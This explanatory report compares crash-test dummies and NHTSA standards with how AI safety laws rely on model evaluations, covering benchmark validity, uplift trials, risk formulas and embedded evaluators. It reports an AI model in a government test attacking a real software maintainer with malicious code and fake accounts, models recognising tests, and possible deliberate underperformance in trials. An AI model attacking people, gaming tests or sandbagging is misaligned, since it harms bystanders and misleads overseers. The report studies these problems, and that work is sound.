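NHTSA is now filling some of the gaps. Its 2026 report to Congress describes tests that load small women's abdomens as a seat belt or steering wheel would, and others that strike their chests from the side. Researchers are also measuring how much the ribs, organs and breast tissue each contribute to the chest's response. They are comparing a foot on the brake with a foot on the accelerator to understand ankle injuries. A separate study will measure the seated posture of living men and women from the 5th to the 95th percentile.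 But most of the cadaver work concerns small women rather than women of average size.

NHTSA argues in its 2024 plan for new dummies that there is "no evidence" that using many dummies is necessary to make crash outcomes more equal. This is weak support for the present pair, because hardly anyone has run the tests that could provide such evidence. NHTSA's argument about cost is stronger. Developing a dummy often takes more than ten years and $20 million, not counting staff. But the European Commission estimated in 2018 that adapting just six popular car models to a THOR-based test would cost about as much. The delay is the bigger objection, since most cars on sale today will be old before a dummy conceived now could be written into law.

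### Older, heavier and reclined people

Age affects survival far more than sex does. GAO cites an NHTSA estimate that a 75-year-old driver is about five times as likely to die as a 21-year-old in a similar crash. In another NHTSA comparison, front passengers aged 85 or older had five times the injury risk of those aged 35 to 54.

Older people may not need their own dummy. If age weakens the ribs more than it changes how the body moves, NHTSA can apply stricter limits to the readings of existing dummies, a possibility its 2024 plan raises for THOR and WorldSID. A chest reading that is acceptable for a 40-year-old could then count as a failure for a 75-year-old.

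Who is protected also depends on the choice of test. Older people are more likely than younger ones to be hurt in slow crashes, but the American star ratings have no frontal test at 25 mph or less. Carmakers may therefore tune belts for fast crashes, which can load a frail chest harder than necessary in a slow one. NHTSA asked for comments in 2013 on a "silver car" rating for older buyers but has not introduced one. NHTSA also puts no dummy in the back seat in its frontal tests, and safety groups told GAO that rear seats are less likely than front seats to have advanced belts. IIHS added a small female dummy in the back seat to one of its frontal tests in 2022.

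Heavier people are harder to represent. More than 40 percent of American adults are obese, which means they have a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30. The largest Hybrid III weighs 223 pounds and stands 6 feet 2 inches tall, which gives it a BMI of about 29. It has the proportions of a big man but lacks the abdominal fat that keeps a lap belt away from the pelvis. In a crash, the belt has to press through that fat before it can hold the pelvis. Extra tissue can also cushion a blow, so researchers cannot assume that every heavier person is at greater risk. Carmakers use the large dummy to check belts and air bags, but NHTSA does not use it in any crash test.

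A reclined seat creates a similar problem, because the pelvis tilts back and can slide under the belt. NHTSA is collecting posture data from volunteers in reclined seats to help position dummies and computer models realistically.

### How a human body model works

A human body model is easier to reshape than a dummy. It divides the skeleton, organs and flesh into small blocks, often more than a million, and gives each block the stiffness and density of its tissue. The computer places the body in a model of the car, with its seat, belt and air bag, and simulates the crash in tiny time steps. At each step, it calculates how much every block has deformed, what forces the blocks exert on their neighbours, and how the blocks move next.

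The model's time steps must be shorter than the time sound takes to cross its smallest block. Sound travels through bone at roughly 3,000 metres per second, so a 3 mm block allows steps of about a millionth of a second. A crash lasting 150 milliseconds therefore takes about 150,000 steps. The model can calculate the stretch at every point along every rib, which a dummy cannot measure. It predicts a fracture where the stretch exceeds what bone of a given age can bear.

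With a computer model, researchers can repeat the same crash and change one feature at a time, which they can't do with a cadaver's ankle once it has broken. NHTSA has used male and female models to study ankle injuries while varying crash speed, direction of impact, brake pedal stiffness and the distance from the knee to the dashboard. In another NHTSA study, skeletal shape and seating position both influenced how men's and women's chest injuries differed. NHTSA has also funded rib cage and pelvis models, built from CT scans, whose shape can be varied so that simulations can represent many average-sized women instead of one.

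To validate a model, researchers simulate tests already run on tissue samples, body parts or whole cadavers, and compare the results. The drop tests by DeWitt and colleagues showed that a good match in one measure does not guarantee a match in another. Models of women depend on the same scarce female cadavers as dummies do. If researchers reshape a male model to a woman's size and check it against scaled male data, they are still treating women as scaled-down men, as dummy designers have done.

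### Can a regulator trust a simulation?

Euro NCAP already used simulation to assess pedestrian protection, and from 2026 its ratings of occupant protection include virtual tests. The proposals NHTSA discussed in its 2024 plan used models of dummies rather than of human bodies. A dummy model is easier to check because engineers can crash the real dummy under the same conditions. But it also has the dummy's faults, so even a perfect model of the small female Hybrid III would have a chest scaled from a man's. Euro NCAP aims to use modelling to make protection more equal by 2032.

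NHTSA sees virtual testing as a supplement to physical tests, and its main objection to relying on it for enforcement concerns the model of the car more than the model of the body. The agency has to check vehicles as factories build them, and it warns that "idealized computer models" may not represent them accurately. It would need each maker's confidential model of the car, which officials told GAO the agency could not verify. For a physical test, the car can be bought from a dealer, and a laboratory can inspect the dummy, compare it with drawings and strike its chest with a probe. Daihatsu's staff had to alter real cars to rig their tests, but a dishonest maker could rig a simulation by editing a file.

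A physical crash can partly check a computer model. The regulator could require the maker to submit its prediction before the test, then accept simulations of other occupants only if the prediction was close. This would catch a model that was wrong about the whole car. The check would be less useful the more a simulation differed from the test, as with an obese passenger or a reclined seat, because the model might match the test with an upright dummy and still be wrong about a belt crossing soft flesh.

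### Better dummies or better cars

In a 2023 report, GAO interviewed 26 experts and organisations and criticised NHTSA for not completing its response to the greater risks faced by women and older people, which it had known about for at least two decades. GAO asked for a plan with milestones but did not recommend an average female dummy or any other particular design. NHTSA published a plan in March 2024, and GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented.

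Jermakian doubts that a female dummy in the driver's seat would do much, because crash tests cannot change which vehicles women are in or what kinds of crashes they have. She recommends automatic emergency braking, especially on the heaviest pickups, and systems that warn drivers who speed or stop them from speeding. These would help whoever is in the other car, even if no one yet knows why women are more easily hurt.

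Newer restraints also seem to have narrowed the gap between women's and men's risk. NHTSA estimates that among belted people in cars without modern air bags and belts, women's risk of death was 21 percent higher than men's. In cars with two front air bags and belts that tighten and then limit their force, women's risk was about 6 percent higher. GAO cites a Florida study that found women's risk of severe injury fell after NHTSA began requiring the small female dummy, but the dummy's effect is hard to separate from that of the new restraints.

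The campaign group VERITY Now wants regulators to require dummies that represent female anatomy and to run the same number and kinds of tests for women as for men. It rejects calls to do more research first. It prefers the THOR-05F dummy, which would improve on the present one but still represents a very small woman.

Neither side's main remedy fully addresses leg and foot injuries, which women suffer more often even when the vehicles are well matched. Jermakian argues that the small female Hybrid III would probably reveal no more about these injuries than the male version does, and that researchers first need to understand how the injuries happen. But NHTSA could have started measuring them long ago. In 2002 it saw "considerable merit" in fitting both adult Hybrid IIIs with instrumented lower legs, then dropped the idea and waited for THOR. Limits based on those sensors might have led carmakers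 to build safer footwells for both sexes, even without an average female dummy.

Engineers designing better restraints still need some way to tell which belt or air bag suits an average woman, so better restraints are not really an alternative to better dummies. NHTSA is building an adjustable mock-up of a car's front seats to find restraint designs that protect women as well as men, focusing on small and average women. For the average woman, the agency will have to rely largely on computer models, because it has no dummy of her size for frontal crashes.

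## What do AI safety rules measure with, and has any of it been validated?

Laws on the most capable AI models also rely on tests of how much harm a product could do. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or tends to do, and developers use the results as evidence about its safety. An evaluation might measure how well a model can break into a computer network, or whether it tries to avoid human oversight. FMVSS 208 specifies a crash, a dummy and a HIC15 limit of 700, whereas the EU and California largely let the AI developer choose the test, the procedure and the limit.

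### What the laws require

Four laws set duties for developers of these models. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (SCL, 2025) gives the European dates. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the two newest American laws.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones |
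| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From 2027, with audits from 2028 |

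*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools" but does not name any. Developers can help show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires them to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. The Code suggests methods, such as question sets, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but does not prescribe a particular test.

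For each of the four risks, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do and decides which are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable but need not be numerical. In a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the sample wording for an unacceptable tier of cyber offence describes a model that can carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication on its own. A developer that adopts this wording still has to decide which test result would show that a model had reached the tier.

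The Code does at least make developers choose their tiers in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that this limits their discretion around the time of release. A developer may revise its framework later but must record what changed and why. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's minimum standard far more demanding than current industry practice.

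California's law is less specific. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to follow its published framework, and not to mislead the public about doing so. The preamble calls for "standardized, and objective reporting", but two developers could use different tests and thresholds and both comply.

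The Illinois audits will let an outside auditor check whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run. But if a framework describes a threshold only in words, two competent auditors might disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

### Counting computation and revenue

The exact numbers in the laws determine whom the rules cover, not how safe a model must be. Under *Article 51* (European Commission) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

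A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but far below the Californian one.

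Computation is attractive as a legal measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and the estimate does not depend on the wording of test questions. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and favour ones that outsiders can verify.

Neither threshold has a risk curve. A model at 10²⁶ operations might be ten times as dangerous as one at 10²⁵, or no more dangerous. Better training methods also increase what a given amount of computation can achieve. If a new method halved the computation needed for a given ability, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations could match an older one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵, but only the older one would exceed the European threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when such improvements make it necessary.

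These faults would be serious in a safety limit, but they matter less in a rule about scope. FMVSS 208 likewise uses a truck's weight rating to decide whether the crash tests apply to it, without treating the rating as a measure of injury.

The EU can also correct mistakes in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The criteria for designation in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the size and quality of training data and the amount of computation, so this correction still relies partly on what went into the model.

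Revenue is an even weaker measure of danger. California requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model has lighter duties. The threshold makes sense as a measure of who can afford the work.

### Do the evaluations test for the right harms?

Injury researchers began with something definite, such as a broken rib, but designers of AI evaluations often begin with an idea such as deception or reasoning, which they have to define before they can test for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review, not limited to safety, of 445 language-model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for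 their construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks, using prepared prompts, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 143, the test was a single exchange with the model, which poorly represents an AI agent working on a task for hours. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative.

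*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies in the EU's Code. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

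Some of the larger counts are misleading. Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of these came under "misalignment with human intent". Most of those 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model can have that knowledge and still disobey its user.

The finding of zero also covers only six benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio's tests of biological risks, which they found OpenAI and Anthropic also used. They checked the AI judge against human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement. But that sample probably contained no questions about evading oversight, so the check could not show whether the judge would recognise one. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) repeats the result as though these six were the only public benchmarks.

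Researchers also test for loss of control outside these benchmarks, so some evidence exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on the relevant capabilities and tendencies as "scattered and unevenly evaluated".

### Do simulations match real use?

Like crash tests, some AI evaluations use a stand-in for a person. To test an AI customer service agent, for example, researchers often have another AI model play the customer. Caban describes a study resembling a matched-pair test, in which Seshadri and colleagues compared how an agent performed on retail tasks when the customers were simulated and when they were real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

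The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests on real people, the simulations underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix both errors. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were less accurate at predicting its results for them. There were similar problems with speakers of Indian English. Like a crash test with only male dummies, a test with one kind of simulated customer can miss how well a product works for everyone else.

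This study is unusually useful because it compares a simulation directly with what it imitates. Researchers cannot easily do the same for dangerous behaviour, because developers try to prevent it outside tests. In July 2026, however, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had real-world effects. The institute had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 live internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

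The institute later replayed the scenario with variations, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Unlike a dummy, whose chest compresses by the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so the newer models' lower attack rate may overstate how safely they would behave elsewhere.

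The Code addresses this problem in its appendices and glossary, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Developers must minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. Evaluations must also have external validity, meaning their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. But a developer may show this by documenting how the test differs from real use, which is much easier than showing that the results predict behaviour in real use.

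### From a score to a chance of harm

NHTSA has a curve that converts a HIC15 score into a risk of skull fracture, but AI evaluations rarely come with one. AI Frontiers notes that developers typically compare a model's results with capability thresholds instead of estimating the risk. The Code requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

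Most safety benchmarks could not support a more precise estimate. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their grades. Yu and colleagues suggest learning from the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

They also show how a developer could begin to connect test scores with real use:

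exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model turns down, and prevalence is the share of real queries that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those for hateful or toxic content. In a collection of real chats, self-harm requests made up 0.05 percent of queries and requests for hateful or toxic content made up 0.14 percent. Multiplying prevalence by the share of requests not refused gives about 11 exposures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hateful or toxic content. Exposure therefore differs sixfold, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

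The method is crude because it counts every answer that is not a refusal as harmful and assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. Two of the four results that Yu and colleagues publish also do not follow from the inputs beside them, apparently because they mixed up two rows of their table. Even correct figures would measure only exposure, meaning how often a model gives a bad answer, and not injury, just as counting how often heads hit dashboards does not show how often skulls break.

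Yu and colleagues come closer to a full estimate for copyright, where courts award damages for the harm. For GPT-4 Turbo, they multiply a 0.6 percent failure rate on copyright prompts by the share of queries that try to get round a model's safeguards, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, the number of queries a year and the typical damages. This gives a liability of roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They offer the figure only as an order of magnitude, but some data support each factor. Researchers have no comparable record of past cases from which to build a risk curve for an AI-assisted pandemic or a model that escapes human control.

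### Would another laboratory get the same result?

A test result depends on the software and instructions around a model as well as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

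In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. Astra beats that score only with its adapted setup.

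Both of Astra's scores can be correct. The standard setup is better for comparing models, and the adapted one shows more of what a model can do. For dangerous abilities the higher score matters more, since a criminal could adapt the setup too. The Code accordingly requires developers to draw out a model's abilities as skillfully as likely misusers would. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but a legal limit of, say, 80 percent on a safety test would be ambiguous unless the rule also specified the setup. A chest acceleration limit of 60 g was ambiguous in the same way until NHTSA specified the design of the dummy.

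Scores can also vary because people or AI models have to judge answers that no simple rule can mark, and they may disagree. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 did not report how well judges agreed after allowing for chance. The papers were chosen to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may differ across the whole field. Tests with a fixed scoring rule also do not need a second judge, because the rule always gives the same output the same score.

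A fixed rule can still be consistently wrong. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. Repeating that test would have produced the same score without revealing the fault.

Some of the tools for consistent testing already exist. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software that lets different laboratories run the same evaluation with the same settings. Test suites such as HarmBench give every model the same harmful requests, though Yu and colleagues object that HarmBench combines very different harms into one overall rate.

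The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. Developers must tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each evaluation, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, five random samples have only about a 5 percent chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must separately hand over any run that materially affects their understanding of a risk.

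A good score also means little to customers if the developer tested a different product. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Daihatsu did something similar when it notched the door linings of its test cars.

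Even an honest developer can have too much influence over a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it used to advertise its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the test's problems. General Motors had a comparable conflict of interest with Hybrid III, but the dummy's drawings were public.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a limit?

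NHTSA sets the injury limits for carmakers, but AI developers mostly set their own risk limits. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to show that their systems are valid and reliable. It gives companies a common vocabulary for this work but does not set an acceptable level of risk.

One part of the Code works somewhat like a numerical limit. A developer can skip parts of the risk assessment if a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on suitable benchmarks and there is no other reason to expect more risk. The developer doesn't need a risk curve, because a model that can do no more than an accepted one is probably no more dangerous. But the reference model can be one that was already on the market when the Code appeared, as long as there are no reasonable grounds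 to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer may then be comparing the new model with one that nobody has assessed under the Code.

The Code also requires a safety margin for errors in the evaluation and for later improvements in the model, but it does not set the margin's size. Carmakers can choose a margin based on how much crash test readings vary, but AI developers have much less data of this kind.

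A developer can declare that it has reached a threshold without a measurement that shows it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, which applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

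Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster.

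Acting on an expectation is sensible when a danger could arrive before anyone has measured it, and Anthropic erred on the side of caution. But a company with the same evidence and less concern about the future could have concluded that it was still below the threshold, and a regulator could not have determined which company was right by repeating a test.

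## Can AI regulation build the missing instruments?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies began building rough versions of four parts of the crash-test system: matched-pair tests, injury risk curves, crash databases and independent laboratories. They face some of the same obstacles that car safety researchers did, along with others that have no parallel in car safety.

### How much does AI help a novice?

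A matched-pair test links a dummy's reading to an injury in a human body. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's benchmark scores with how much it helps people do a dangerous task. Researchers call this help "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as an increase in human capability from access to AI. To measure it, they randomly assign some participants to use AI and others to use only the internet.

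The largest such trial in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make is not known to cause disease.

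Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Benchmarks had suggested that AI would help a great deal, since the leading model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Among participants with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and those with AI generally got further through each task. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

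The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the hardest task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment.

A second trial found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some with a 13-hour time limit. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

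The two results are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A high benchmark score may therefore predict that a model will help with planning, but not that it will help with execution, much as HIC tracks brain strain well in straight blows to the face but poorly in other impacts.

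Each trial also gives only one point on a possible curve. NHTSA's chest injury curves were based on 63 cadaver tests, whereas Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks testing one generation of models. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out.

Companies run smaller trials before a release, and the results can disagree. For Claude Opus 4, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift ratio of 2.53, while Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give 1.82 in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Anthropic's warning level was 2 in the trials that produced the lower figure, so the two figures fall on opposite sides of it.

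Small trials are also easy to overinterpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developers, compares how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. It concludes that neither model offered material help but also says that the study was not statistically significant, and a trial too small to detect an effect cannot show that there is none.

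### Risk curves made from expert opinion

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to estimate risk when there are few recorded injuries. They divide a type of harm into three factors:

expected harm = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. Experts estimate these values first without AI, and then with a model that has a given benchmark score. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the harm would rise to $400 million, of which AI would account for $300 million.

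*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Murray showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. For each task, Murray asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. The answers give a probability at each level of ability, as an injury risk curve does, but the data are expert opinions rather than observed injuries.

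The laboratory trial offers a rare check on opinions of this kind. The table compares the share of participants who finished the core tasks with what people had expected:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and the rate they predicted for the AI group was about five times too high. This was only one trial with few successes, but it is a reason to doubt a risk curve based entirely on such judgements.

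Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to cybercrime, for which some records exist. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion, with almost three-quarters of the increase coming from low-skill crime such as phishing. They chose many of the inputs themselves and left out AI's help to defenders, so the total is useful mainly for showing which data are missing.

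Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed limit on a direct test in which an AI model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model released before 2026 had completed all 32. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under the proposal, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate was distinguishable from zero. The test software, number of attempts and computing budget would be fixed in advance.

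The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a decision does not depend on one lucky run. This does not work, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The test can also miss a dangerous model, since one that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. More attempts would reduce that chance. Even with these faults, the proposal is closer to FMVSS 208 than a threshold described only in words is, because another laboratory could repeat the test.

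### What incident reports can show

The incident reports that the new AI laws require could become the equivalent of a crash database. Reports of self-driving car crashes show how easily people can misread such data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines NHTSA's order that companies report crashes involving automated driving. The reports do not adjust for how far each company's cars have driven. Several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

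The same problem would affect AI models. Suppose model A has 40 incidents in a billion conversations and model B has 10 in 100 million. A has more incidents, but B's rate is two and a half times as high. The rates could also be misleading if B's customers use it for riskier work or its developer looks harder for problems. According to Lin and colleagues, a fair comparison needs the same definition of an incident, a measure of use, similar conditions and a suitable comparison group.

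Waymo has come closer to this in driving. Researchers compared crashes in 7.14 million miles of its driverless trips with benchmarks for human drivers. They needed detailed mileage records from Waymo, which was best able to supply them but also had an interest in the result. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate would take hundreds of millions of miles.

Incident reports can reveal a fault without showing how often it occurs, as investigations of individual crashes did with air bags. But an investigator of an AI incident first has to know that a model was involved. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record AI's contribution. Participants in the workshop behind the paper suggested legally protecting people who disclose risks in good faith and having a trusted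 third party collect reports, as NASA does for aviation.

### Testers inside the companies

NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer, but an outsider who wants to examine an unreleased AI model needs its developer's permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's. The company compared the arrangement to having examiners work inside a bank. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

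Those redactions can still cover a great deal, as they did in METR's November report on AI's role in Anthropic's research. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

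OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Two of the projects show the range of the work. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of this work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. This review is more like checking a crash test dummy than running a crash test, and it may be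 more useful while so few tests have evidence of validity.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them employee-level access. The level of access matters because testing only the finished model misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do harm inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it.

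But access does not replace a repeatable test, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also said of the METR arrangement. NHTSA's laboratories follow a published procedure, and a carmaker that fails can face a recall, while the embedded assessors work by agreement with the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may not achieve much if findings have little influence on development decisions.

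### Where the comparison with cars fails

A car normally behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests, as US regulators revealed in 2015, but only because engineers had programmed them to. An AI model can recognise a test without anyone intending it to, as newer Claude models seemed to do in the UK AI Security Institute's replays of its July 2026 incident. The model that had carried out the original attack often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful, so a questionnaire about its values would have been a poor substitute for watching what it did.

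Measurements of ability can also be distorted if a model recognises that it is being tested. In Anthropic's expert trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful with dangerous biology than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that this could be chance, but that a model might also deliberately do worse if it recognises such a trial. Laboratories can make tests more realistic and examine how models behave in ordinary use, but no qualification test yet guarantees that a model will behave the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests.

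The lack of an injury record is harder to overcome, and it kept Anterola and colleagues from proposing a limit for biology. Uncertainty also arises because a biological attack has several stages, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. If three stages have chances of 50, 10 and 10 percent, the overall chance is 0.5 percent. Perfect help with the first stage would raise it only to 1 percent, yet existing tests are best at measuring the early, informational stages.

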